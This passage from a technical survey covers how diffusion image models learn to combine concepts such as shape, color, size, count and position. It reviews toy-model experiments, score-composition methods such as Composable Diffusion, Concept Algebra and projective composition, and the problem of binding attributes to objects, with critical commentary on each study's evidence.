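where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is its vector of output weights. A sparse autoencoder writes an activation in the same form but only approximates it. If diffusion-model neurons proved as legible as Cammarata reports for Qwen3-32B, researchers could use this sum without training a dictionary or losing anything in reconstruction. It would still leave out what the attention layers add, including everything that image positions read from the words of the prompt.

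## Learning to combine shape, color and size in small models

A dictionary may contain one feature for "red" and another for "dress", but this doesn't show that the model can draw an object in red if its training pictures showed that object only in other colors. This is hard to test on a public model because nobody has a full record of which combinations its training pictures contained. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in new colors, but with pandas it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead. They guessed that the training data lacked pandas in other colors.

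Researchers who train small models on synthetic pictures know the shape, color and size of every object, and they can leave out a chosen combination while keeping each of its parts in other pictures. A model that can still generate the missing combination has achieved compositional generalization. Small models also take so little compute to train that researchers can repeat the training with different data and random seeds.

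### A cube of eight combinations

Okawa and colleagues made images of 28 × 28 pixels, each showing one circle or triangle on a blank background. The object was red or blue, and large or small. The U-Net received shape, color and size as binary values instead of a written prompt, which ruled out errors by a text encoder.

The eight combinations form the corners of a cube, and each edge joins two that differ in one property. The team called this cube a concept graph and defined the distance between two combinations as the number of properties that differ.

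| Combinations | Use | Distance from the nearest trained combination |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, large red triangle, small red circle, large blue circle | Training | 0 |
| Small red triangle, large blue triangle, small blue circle | Withheld | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | Withheld | 2 |

After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the team generated 50 pictures per combination. Three linear classifiers predicted shape, color and size, and the team multiplied their results to get the score. The classifiers made no errors on real pictures from the dataset.

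The model learned the trained combinations first, then those at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle, at distance 2. Shapes and sizes were roughly right by the 4th epoch, but until about the 10th most objects were red, like three of the four trained combinations. Blue appeared at distance 1 around the 20th epoch and at distance 2 around the 40th. With background color added as a fourth property, the model learned combinations in the same order, up to distance 3.

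When the team varied the number of large blue circles in the training set, the model needed surprisingly few, about ten, to start changing colors. It needed more examples to change shape.

### Why the combined score jumps

A product of three accuracies stays low until all three are high. If the model is equally accurate on each concept, and its mistakes on them are unrelated, the scores are:

| Accuracy on each concept | Average of the three | Share of pictures with all three right |
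|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5³ = 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99³ = 0.970 |

Between the first two rows, the average rises by 0.4 and the product by 0.6. Okawa and colleagues call this multiplicative emergence and suggest it partly explains why large models sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly.

They illustrate it with a simple probability model. Suppose a network learns each of $n$ concepts with probability $p$ at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it knows all of them after $t$ steps is

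$$P = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n .$$

With $p = 0.05$, this reaches 0.9 after 45 steps for one concept, 66 for three and 87 for nine. Tripling the number of concepts adds only about 21 steps, so a network that has nearly mastered the separate concepts should soon master many combinations.

This account only partly fits the actual run. The model got shape and size right long before color, so for most of training the product was close to the color score alone. Multiplication explains why early progress on shape and size didn't show in the combined score. But the late jump came mainly from the color score, whose abrupt improvement the formula doesn't account for.

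The arithmetic also requires mistakes to be independent. Suppose half of the pictures have the right shape and half have the right color. The share with both right is 0.25 if the mistakes are unrelated, 0.5 if the same pictures have the right shape and color, and 0 if no picture has both.

The training data can create such a dependence. In another experiment, the only small objects in the training set were blue triangles. When the team asked for small red or blue circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in the data separated "small" from "triangle". Further training on small circles, one of the missing combinations, didn't fix this and made the model forget other combinations it had learned.

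Distance on the graph did not reliably predict the outcome either. The team repeated both experiments with two mirrored versions of each training set. Training failed on one mirrored version of the ordinary set and succeeded on one mirrored version of the difficult set. The order of learning in the main experiment is therefore a tendency that depends on which corners of the cube the training set covers.

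Okawa and colleagues found a similar but less regular order with CelebA portraits, using gender, smiling and hair color. One combination withheld from training improved before those the model had trained on. The classifiers for these attributes were less accurate here, at 96%, 86% and 95%. If their errors were independent, even perfect pictures would score only about 0.78.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

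In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, but withheld small blue ones. At intervals during training, they plotted the model's pictures in a "concept space" with one axis for color and one for size, using classifier scores as coordinates.

The model's learning path depended on what the researchers call concept signal, the amount by which a picture changes when one concept changes. Making red and blue more alike weakened the color signal, and making the size difference bigger strengthened the size signal. The model learned concepts with a stronger signal faster. When asked for a small blue circle, it at first produced small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if color did. In both cases it produced a combination it had been trained on that matched the request on the property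 with the stronger signal. Later, its outputs turned sharply toward small blue circles.

The team suspected that the model could already combine the concepts at the turn, although ordinary prompts didn't yet show it. They tested this on saved copies of the model in two ways:

- In overprompting, they exaggerated the requested color. If the training data described blue as roughly (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) in red, green and blue, they requested values as extreme as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
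- In a latent intervention, they edited the vector $h$ into which the network converts the request, adding its "blue" component and subtracting its "large" component:

$$h' = h + \alpha h_{\text{blue}} - \beta h_{\text{large}} .$$

Both methods produced small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. Neither method worked much earlier than 6,000 steps, which suggests that the models lacked the ability before then.

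The comparison is biased toward the interventions, because the team tried several strengths and, for overprompting, kept the best result. The overprompting result may also have a simpler explanation. The model may already have shifted small circles slightly toward blue, and the exaggerated request pushed the color far enough for the classifier to accept it. The model would still be responding to color in small objects, but that is a weaker ability than the term "hidden capability" suggests.

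The team also tested its account by replacing the part that converts the request into a vector in copies of the model from earlier in training with the same part from the fully trained model. In some runs, these copies could then draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other methods. This supports the team's account, since the rest of the network could evidently already draw them and the conversion of the request was preventing it. In other runs, the swap didn't help.

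On CelebA, the team withheld images of women with hats from training. Latent interventions began to produce such images after about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still had not done so after two million.

Incomplete descriptions caused a different failure. In a version with circles and triangles, the team deleted the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. As the share of incomplete descriptions grew, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones, because the model had learned redness as part of being a triangle. With half of the descriptions incomplete, three of five runs with ordinary prompts still failed after 2,000 steps, but overprompting worked in all five after about 1,000.

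### Are the two coordinates stored separately?

These experiments evaluate the model by the images it generates. *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also examines the model's activations. Each image contained one blurred spot, and the model received the spot's horizontal and vertical position, $x$ and $y$, as input. A factorized representation encodes $x$ and $y$ in separate sets of directions in activation space, so changing one does not affect how the other is encoded.

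For ordinary pictures, this is hard to tell from the shape of the activations, since two separate lines and one joint sheet both look like a flat plane. The team therefore joined the left edge of the picture to the right and the top to the bottom, so that a spot leaving on one side returned on the other. Each coordinate then runs around a circle, and all positions together form a torus. A factorized torus needs four dimensions, two for each circle:

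$$(\cos x,\ \sin x,\ \cos y,\ \sin y).$$

A doughnut shape fits into three dimensions, but its coordinates mix $x$ and $y$, as in $(R + r\cos y)\cos x$. The two kinds of storage can therefore be told apart by their geometry.

The team recorded one U-Net layer outside the bottleneck, where the signal was weak, probably because the shortcuts carry most of the information past it. They estimated the number of dimensions in use by the participation ratio,

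$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 4, 4, 1 and 1 give only 2.9. The ratio rose early in training, then fell and settled near 7, higher than either torus requires.

Two further tests explain the excess. The directions for $x$ were mostly at right angles to those for $y$, as in a factorized torus. In a factorized torus, varying $y$ should also trace a circle in the same plane whatever the value of $x$, but in the model the planes for different values of $x$ were almost at right angles to each other. Liang and colleagues call this "hyper-factorized". The model treated the positions along one axis rather like separate categories that overlap only with their neighbors.

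If so, the model should combine familiar values well but handle unfamiliar ones badly. To test this, the team used pictures of a vertical stripe crossing a horizontal one, and left out of the training data every picture in which either stripe lay near the middle (positions 13 to 19 of 32).

| Training pictures | Result in the withheld band |
|---|---|
| Crossings outside the band | Familiar coordinate mostly right, unfamiliar one mostly wrong |
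| The same crossings, plus single stripes at all positions | Both coordinates mostly right |
| Single stripes only | Usually one stripe instead of a crossing |

The model therefore needed to see every value of each coordinate and at least some examples of the two together, though a few crossings partly visible at the edge of the picture were enough. Training on single stripes also helped the model place spots, even though spots look quite different, and it placed up to 70% of them correctly in the withheld regions. With spot pictures alone, the number needed for 60% accuracy grew with the square of the picture's width, but when the training set included single stripes, the total number of pictures needed grew only in proportion to the width.

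The evidence linking the geometry to the behavior is indirect. The torus measurements come from a model trained on spots, while the clearest tests of combination come from models trained on stripes. The team also didn't edit the activations to test whether changing the directions for $x$ would move the spot without changing its $y$ position.

Storing concepts separately may not be enough for a network to combine them in new ways. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained simple image decoders, not diffusion models, to draw a spot from perfectly separate codes for $x$ and $y$. If the training set had no spots in the middle of the picture, the decoders drew several spots when given a position there, apparently by overlaying memorized pictures that matched one coordinate or the other. Later layers had mixed the two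 codes. Cleanly separate directions for "red" and "cube" therefore don't guarantee that a network can draw a red cube if it has never seen one.

### Two or more objects

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026), Jeong, Uselis and colleagues used rendered scenes with up to ten objects and withheld far more combinations. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers of about 90 million parameters on three tasks, each with 100 combinations (10 × 10). The first task paired the color of a sphere with the color of a cube, the second paired a color with a count from one to ten, and the third paired a color with the angle of a sphere relative to a brown reference sphere.

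The team withheld combinations evenly by removing diagonals from the 10 × 10 table. Each diagonal contains ten combinations, one from every row and column, so every color, count and angle stays in the training set. They removed 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8 diagonals. With eight removed, the training set paired each color with only two counts.

Accuracy on withheld combinations fell in all three tasks as the team removed more diagonals. The paper shows these results as curves without printed values, but the order is clear:

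| Task | Loss of accuracy on withheld combinations | Typical error with half of them withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes (two colors) | Smallest | A similar color, such as red or blue for purple |
| Counting | Larger | One object too many or too few |
| Spatial relations | Largest | Angles scattered widely |

More training pictures helped, but with 10,000 to 100,000 pictures the decline remained, and longer training did not help. The models stayed accurate throughout on attributes and relations in combinations they had trained on, so their failure with relations is specific to new combinations.

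Counting was the hardest task to learn. In simpler versions of the tasks, with nothing withheld from training, accuracy on colors and angles was above 90% at every dataset size from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. Counting accuracy was almost perfect with 2,000 pictures, because the model had memorized them, but dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000. It recovered at 100,000, where the U-Net reached 96%. With 10,000 pictures, the model always drew a single sphere correctly but drew ten spheres correctly in only 44% of attempts. Its counting accuracy peaked early in training and then fell, although the training loss kept improving and the pictures stayed sharp.

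Much of the difficulty with counting came from letting objects appear anywhere in the picture. When the team restricted each object to its own part of a grid, counting improved greatly. In a more realistic test with cars and 10,000 pictures, accuracy was 99.2% with the grid and 70.0% without it. But with withheld combinations of color and count, the grid helped little overall, because counting improved while color got worse.

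The order of difficulty partly reflects how the team defined the tasks. A spatial relation was one of ten angular ranges, each 18 degrees wide, which is much finer than "left of" or "above". The errors were widely scattered, though, which suggests that the narrow ranges aren't the whole explanation, since a model that was merely imprecise would mostly choose a neighboring range. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* addresses the separate question of how a successful model turns a relation into positions.

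### Why single objects looked easier

Okawa and colleagues withheld four of eight combinations, the same share as five diagonals out of ten, so a smaller withheld share does not explain why the earlier studies succeeded. Jeong and colleagues point to the inputs instead. The single-object studies drew colors and sizes from continuous ranges, so the training set covered many intermediate values, and a new combination was never far from familiar ones. Jeong and colleagues gave the model each color, count or angle as an unrelated category, so it had to learn from the pictures that seven is close to eight.

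When a picture contains both a sphere and a cube, the model must also keep track of which color belongs to which object, a problem that doesn't arise with a single circle. In another test, the team withheld pairs of everyday objects, such as two laptops, and the model often drew only one of the pair. Models can sometimes handle extra objects, however. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* links this success to local scores, in which each part of the picture depends on only a few pixels and conditions.

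### From small models to large ones

Nearly all this evidence concerns outputs, specifically which combinations a model can draw after a given kind of training. Because the training data were controlled, the conclusions about cause are unusually strong. The main evidence about internal representations is the torus measurements, which come from one layer of a network that drew a single spot. Park and colleagues' interventions give less direct evidence about these representations. They show that part of the network could respond correctly to a different input, but because they edited the encoded request and not the image activations, they don't locate a feature for "blue" or "small" in the feature maps.

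Larger models give some support to the output results. Stable Diffusion 3 scores above 80% on single-object tasks in the GenEval benchmark, but often below 50% when a prompt involves several objects. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned its medium version on 1,500 pictures with captions about counts or positions. Training loss fell for both, but accuracy rose for positions and fell for counts, as in the small models with limited data. This supports the finding that counting is fragile, but it doesn't test the ranking for withheld combinations, because nobody knows which combinations the original training data lacked.

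Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. The exact thresholds, such as ten blue circles or 6,000 steps, surely depend on the toy setting. Park and colleagues report that overprompting also helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 with unusual combinations, but they present this only as a proof of concept with a few examples.

The role of the encoded request is less settled. In Park and colleagues' small model, the encoding sometimes prevented the network from drawing a combination it was already capable of drawing. Jeong and colleagues trained their U-Net with a frozen encoder that kept the concepts well separated, but accuracy on withheld combinations hardly improved. A frozen CLIP text encoder helped their diffusion transformer more, but accuracy still fell as they withheld more combinations. A better text encoder may therefore fix some failures in large models,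 but it probably won't be enough when the denoising network hasn't learned to recombine concepts.

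## Adding concepts together: when it works and when it fails

The small models in the previous section received the whole request at once. Another approach is to run a trained network separately for each concept and add up its predictions at every denoising step. The mathematics is simple enough that we can prove when this must work and define precisely what it means for two concepts to be separate.

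### The score and the rule for adding

At each noise level, noisy pictures $z$ have a probability density $p(z)$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

$$s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z) .$$

The score has one entry for every number in the picture and points in the direction that increases the picture's probability fastest. The network's noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of the score, $-\hat\varepsilon/\sigma_t$. For a Gaussian with center $m$ and variance 1, the score at $z$ is $m - z$, an arrow from $z$ to the center.

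Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived a rule for combining concepts A and B. They assumed that the two are independent given the picture, so that once the picture is known, A says nothing more about B. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(z\mid A,B) \propto p(z)\,p(A\mid z)\,p(B\mid z), \qquad p(A\mid z) \propto \frac{p(z\mid A)}{p(z)} .$$

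Substituting the second formula into the first and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$s_{AB} = s + (s_A - s) + (s_B - s).$$

The combined score is the unconditional score plus the difference between each concept's conditional score and the unconditional score. With two concepts, the sampler runs the network three times per step. In practice, it also multiplies each difference by a weight $w$. With one concept, the rule is classifier-free guidance with $w = 1+\omega$.

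Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, and the base distribution is a Gaussian centered at (0, 0) with variance 1. Concept A moves the center to (2, 0) and concept B moves it to (0, −1). The rule gives

$$-z + (2,0) + (0,-1) = (2,-1) - z ,$$

which is the score of a Gaussian centered at (2, −1), as wanted. Adding the two concept scores without correcting for the base would give $(2,-1) - 2z$, whose center is (1, −0.5), only halfway there.

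Now suppose that both concepts act on the same axis, with A pulling the center to 2 and B to −1. The sum centers at 1 and satisfies neither. (A sum is also the same in any order, so it can't record which color belongs to which object.)

The independence assumption can fail on the noisy pictures the sampler works with. It holds almost automatically for clean pictures, because you can usually tell whether a clean picture contains a dog. A noisy picture leaves it uncertain whether concepts A and B are present, so if the training pictures rarely show them together, evidence for A is also evidence against B.

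Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. They trained on 30,000 images, each containing one to five objects and labeled with the position of only one. When they combined three positions, accuracy was 24.02% higher than with the best alternative. The model had been trained on images with three objects, but never on labels that gave three positions.

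### Concept Algebra

Adding the score for "Baroque painting" also adds whatever else the phrase implies, such as typical Baroque subjects. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, replaced one part of the score instead:

1. Write prompts that differ only in the concept to be changed, such as "a man" and "a woman".
2. At each step, compute the score for each prompt and subtract the first from the others. The differences span the concept's subspace at the current noisy picture.
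3. Keep the original prompt's score outside this subspace and use the new prompt's score inside it.

With $P$ as the projection onto the subspace, the edited score is

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-P)\,s_{\text{orig}} + P\,s_{\text{new}} .$$

Suppose the first of two axes represents style. If the original score is (1, 3) and a style prompt's score is (4, −2), the combined score is (4, 3). It takes the 4 from the style prompt and keeps the 3 from the original, while the −2 is discarded because it is unrelated to style.

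The theory assumes that one part of the picture depends only on the first concept, another part depends only on the second, and an invertible function assembles the picture from these parts and a remainder unrelated to either concept. The team calls this causal separability. The probability is then a product, so the score is a sum with one term per concept. The team also proved that a concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L-1$ dimensions at each noisy picture, so a two-valued concept needs only one.

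The proof shows that the style and content contributions are additive, but not that they are orthogonal. If they overlap, projecting onto the style subspace also changes some of the content. Editing faces with single directions had the same problem when the "glasses" direction overlapped with the "age" direction.

In the main experiment, the team combined seven styles with seven unlikely subjects, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten people compared the pictures from Stable Diffusion:

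| Method | Share of judgments in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Concept Algebra | 47.6% |
| Adding scores | 16.4% |
| Ordinary prompt | 16.2% |
| None (all bad) | 19.8% |

This is a clear preference, but the comparison may have favored Concept Algebra, which used only the original prompt for the first 20% of the steps, when much of the layout forms. The team ran score addition with Liu and colleagues' software, apparently without protecting the layout in this way.

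As expected under the assumption, the method failed to transfer sex from deer to people. The team took a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and applied it to a portrait of a nurse, but the nurse's sex did not change. Antlers show that a deer is male but can't show this for a person, so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. This is only one example, however.

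We also can't infer much about the network's internal features from this result. The score is the network's output, and Wang and colleagues argue that its structure follows from probability theory, whatever the architecture. So even if the score has a subspace for style, the network may not have a style feature in any layer.

### Projective composition

Liu and colleagues' rule multiplies distributions, so in theory it can never produce a picture that one of them excludes, yet in practice it sometimes does. Suppose one distribution contains only pictures with a single object at the lower left, and another contains only pictures with a single object at the upper right. A picture with both objects has probability zero under each, so its probability under the product is also zero.

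Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, started by defining success. For each distribution $p_i$, a function $\Pi_i$ extracts the aspect that matters, such as the pixels around one position or the style. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if

$$\Pi_i \sharp \hat p = \Pi_i \sharp p_i \quad\text{for every } i,$$

meaning that the extracted aspect has the same distribution under $\hat p$ as under $p_i$. The other aspects may differ, so $\hat p$ can contain pictures that no $p_i$ contains.

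They then proved that adding scores achieves this under a condition called factorized conditionals. The numbers that make up a picture must split into separate, independent groups, one per concept plus a remainder. Each concept must change only its own group and leave the rest as they are in a common base distribution. Then at most one of the differences $s_i - s$ is nonzero at any pixel, so each concept in effect pastes its object onto the base. Because noise affects each number independently, the groups stay separate at every noise level, so ordinary sampling gives the right result.

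The base need not be the unconditional distribution, and the choice matters a great deal. Bradley and colleagues tried to combine up to nine positions in CLEVR scenes:

| Pictures for each concept | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One object at the chosen position | Empty scene | Works for several objects, then gets worse |
| One object at the chosen position | One object anywhere | Fails, often with no objects at all |
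| An object at the chosen position and up to four others | One to five objects anywhere | Works beyond five objects, with some artifacts |

A simplified calculation explains the second row. Suppose that concept $i$ sets the $i$-th of $n$ numbers to 1 and the rest to 0, and the goal is to set all of them to 1. At any point where all $n$ numbers are equal, all the concepts assign the same probability, and so does the unconditional base, which is their average. The ratios $p_i/p$ therefore all equal 1, leaving only the base, which peaks along this line at $1/n$ instead of 1. With four concepts, each object would appear at a quarter of its strength. An empty base gives the correct value of 1.

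In the third row, each concept's pictures look like the base except that one object is guaranteed to appear, so the condition nearly holds. Liu and colleagues trained on pictures of this kind, which helps explain why their rule worked.

### Concepts that share pixels

A style covers the whole picture, so "oil painting" and "dog" can't occupy separate pixels. Bradley and colleagues extended the theorem to any smooth, invertible transformation of the picture into features. If some such transformation puts the concepts in separate features, adding their scores defines the correct combination, even if nobody knows the transformation.

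Ordinary sampling is guaranteed to work for this combination only if the transformation is orthogonal, like a rotation, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a rotation but not after stretching. In one test with a network that drew colored squares, red and blue combined correctly, but red and yellow produced only a yellow square. In pixel values, yellow (1, 1, 0) overlaps with red (1, 0, 0), while blue (0, 0, 1) does not.

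CLEVR objects behaved similarly. Yellow combined with blue, cyan and magenta, but not with brown, gray, green or red. Yellow objects differ from the gray background mainly in the blue channel, and the colors that worked are those whose blue channel resembles the background's. More elaborate samplers also failed on the other colors, although the theorem implies that a correct combination exists.

In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), adding "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" produced a dog in a red hat, while adding "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" produced a strange result. This fits the theory, since both prompts in the second pair specify the photo's subject. But the team did not measure whether the concepts were separate in SDXL, and inferring that they were from the successful picture would be circular.

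### More objects than in training

Bradley's follow-up, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (September 2025), returns to a single network that receives the whole request. It asks whether a network trained on CLEVR scenes with one to three objects can draw more, a test known as length generalization. All the standard models were U-Nets with 124 million parameters, trained on 500,000 images per object count. They differed in how they received the positions:

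- The first received a 16 × 16 grid with every object marked.
- The second received the same grid with only one randomly chosen object marked.
- The third received a list of all the coordinates, in random order.

A local conditional score is one in which each pixel depends on only some of the other pixels and some of the conditions:

$$s[z\mid c](i) = \nabla \log p\,[\,z_{N_i}\mid c_{L_i}](i).$$

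The set $N_i$ contains the pixels that matter for pixel $i$, often its neighborhood, and $L_i$ contains the conditions that matter for it. Bradley proved that if these sets match the groups described above, a distribution has local conditional scores exactly when it is a projective composition of its own single-condition distributions. A network with such scores can therefore draw an object at each marked position, however many positions are marked.

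To measure locality, Bradley removed one position at a time from the request and recorded how much the prediction changed at that position and at each of the others. A model was more local if a larger share of the total change occurred at the removed position. In the first model at high noise, the prediction at each position depended on whether the request included that position. In the other two models, it depended on distant positions in the request or on none. Across seven ways of training, each measured at three points during training, more local models had better length generalization.

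For the causal test, the researchers forced the two failing designs to work locally. The new network denoised one 40-pixel-wide patch at a time, received only the positions inside that patch, and kept only the central 8 × 8 pixels of its output. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could draw, based on 1,024 pictures per setting.

| Objects in training pictures | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, forced locality | List, forced locality |
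|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | – |

Forcing locality has a large effect. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole picture, the failure returned, so the patch procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement. Locality probably helps because a network that sees only a patch can't learn that pictures never contain more than three objects. The test shows that locality is enough for success in these scenes, but not that the first model succeeded because of it.

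The standard for success is lenient. A model must draw the full number of objects in at least half of the pictures and leave out no more than two in at least 90%. Two entries fall short of this on the published counts. The list model trained on one to five objects drew six or more in 40% of pictures, and the list model with forced locality drew nine or more in 43%. The latter also placed objects inaccurately, but it drew at least seven in 92% of pictures, far more than the three that the unmodified list model managed.

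Models that received colors instead of positions could also generate more objects than they saw in training, seven instead of five. Colors have no fixed place in the picture, so any separation between them must be in the model's features. This result rests on 64 pictures per setting, counted by hand, with a success threshold of only 25%.

### Looking for locality in SDXL

Bradley then used SDXL with a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. Each pixel's prediction depended mostly on nearby pixels, especially at low noise. But removing a word changed the prediction in nearly the same way at different places, so the words did not act locally. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right positions. Attention heat maps can outline each animal, so they evidently don't capture a word's full effect.

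The search for separate features used 24 prompts: eight animals, seven art styles, six foods and three accessories. For each prompt, Bradley averaged the activations of SDXL's transformer blocks over ten seeds and subtracted the average for an empty prompt. If every concept had its own features, any two of the resulting vectors would be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.

The similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. Bradley takes this as evidence of local conditional scores in feature space, strongest near the bottleneck and at high noise. The evidence is weak because the theory requires a similarity of 0 between categories, well below the observed 0.3 or so, and even 0 would not be sufficient. Similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times that between categories in the activations, compared with 1.42 times for the finished pixels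 and 1.31 times for the compressed image, so the advantage over pixels is small. Almost any useful representation would also make "dog" more similar to "cat" than to "Van Gogh".

SDXL's training data are not public, so Bradley repeated the analysis on a model trained on 50 million known Flickr images and found similar ratios, 1.49 to 1.68. This model produced some plausible pictures of a cow jumping over a candlestick, and a keyword search found no such scene in its training captions. The search did find a mural of a cat eating sushi, so even an odd combination may appear in the training data.

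### A vector for each concept in the prompt

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) tried to build separate concepts directly. They worked on the encoded prompts of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, each of which contains about 1.3 million numbers, and did not examine the image activations.

This sparse autoencoder uses concepts the researchers listed in advance, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun", whereas an ordinary one discovers its features. Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which is zero in prompts without the concept and has the same learned values in every prompt with it. Training adjusts these values and a decoder matrix to reproduce about 1,500 encoded prompts. To change brown hair to blond, the researchers set the brown-hair block to zero, filled in the blond-hair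 block, decoded the result, and passed it to the image model.

The training prompts left out blond hair with blue eyes in certain settings. The team checked more than 50 pictures by eye, and the hair changed color correctly in all of them. They also replaced a gun in a character's hands with a coffee or a cola. Other parts of the picture often changed too. The team says hair color may be an easy case.

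The dictionary is simpler than it seems. Because each block has fixed values, the decoder always turns it into the same vector $u_k$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{k\in S} u_k ,$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts in the prompt. One number per block could represent the same sums as ten. The experiment therefore tests whether an encoded prompt is roughly a sum of fixed concept vectors, and for these prompts the answer seems to be yes. The example prompts all follow nearly the same sentence pattern, which makes this easier, and the team did not compare the edit with simply writing "blond" in the prompt. The combination was new only to the dictionary. The image model had almost certainly seen blond people with blue eyes.

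### Finding the parts from one picture

All these methods need someone to supply the concepts. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, instead started from one picture of an unseen combination and used the score to find its parts:

1. Add noise to the picture at several levels and follow the unconditional score uphill to a nearby peak of probability. Each peak is, after rescaling, a clean picture, which the team calls a prototype.
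2. Describe each prototype as a Gaussian, with a center and a variance for every pixel.
3. Choose a few prototypes that together account for as many pixels of the original picture as possible.
4. Multiply their Gaussians, giving the most weight at each pixel to the prototype that fits best there.
5. Use the score of the product, which has an exact formula, in place of a prompt during guidance.

The weights in step 4 reduce the conflict from the one-axis example. Where two prototypes give different values for a pixel, the result comes mostly from the better match, so it need not be between the two.

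The first test used colored handwritten digits, with 120 combinations of digit, digit color and background color for training and 40 withheld. The second used CelebA portraits, with 51 combinations of 14 attributes for training and 23 withheld. The team compared the generated pictures with real pictures of the same withheld combination. The F1 score in the table is high only if the generated pictures look like the real ones and cover their variety.

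| Method | Digits, F1 | Portraits, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest trained combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Three closest combinations, scores added | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian around the original picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Product of prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| The same, after further training on its own output | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The method works well for digits. For portraits, the product of prototypes scored below a plain Gaussian around the original picture, and after further training it scored only slightly higher than the Gaussian. The product's portraits were mostly realistic (precision 74.5%) but covered little of the variety in real portraits (recall 9.0%).

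The prototypes are whole pictures, so the method doesn't yield a nameable feature for "smiling" or "green". The original picture also already shows the complete combination, so this tests generalizing from one example more than combining concepts to meet a new request. Another limit, which the team notes, is that every digit, color and facial attribute in the withheld combinations had already appeared in training.

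## Binding attributes and positions to objects

A model that represents "a red cube and a blue sphere" by adding up four concept vectors has a problem, because the order of the terms makes no difference:

$$v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}} = v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{sphere}} .$$

The right-hand side is the sum for "a blue cube and a red sphere". The sum records which concepts should be in the picture, but not which color goes with which shape. Binding means keeping track of these pairs. Spatial relations raise the same problem, since "a cube above a sphere" and "a sphere above a cube" contain the same words.

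### Separate places or joint codes

A network can keep the pairs apart by storing them at different image positions. If the positions where the cube forms hold "red" plus "cube", and those where the sphere forms hold "blue" plus "sphere", neither sum is ambiguous. But this works only once each object has a position. At the start of denoising, the network still has to assign those positions and match each object with the right color word, so the pairing must come from something other than position. Separate storage is also not enough to represent relations such as "above", which involve two positions at once.

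Alternatively, the text encoder can put a joint code for "red cube" into the vector for "cube". A joint code differs from a sum of separate codes for color and shape. For example, if red is 1 and blue is −1, and cube is 1 and sphere is −1, a joint code can include the product of the color and shape values as a third number.

| | Color | Shape | Color × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
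| Blue sphere | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red sphere | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The scenes have the same codes in the first two columns but different codes in the third. Because a product follows a rule, it also gives a code to pairs that never occurred in training, whereas an encoder that memorizes an unrelated code for each pair has none for a new pair. A joint code for "red cube" doesn't specify where the cube is in the picture.

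### Two attention heads that place the objects

*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, by Binxu Wang, Jingxuan Fan and Xu Pan, shows both solutions in small models. The team trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each with two different shapes, one red and one blue. The captions described one of eight spatial relations, as in "red square is above and to the left of blue circle", and often left out a color. Text influenced the image only through cross-attention.

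The models differed in their text encoders. One used T5, a language model trained only on text, and another used CLIP's text encoder. A third used random embeddings, which give every word a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the sentence. The random vector for "square" contains nothing about the neighboring words, so that model has to compute which words belong together itself. The table gives results for the largest models.

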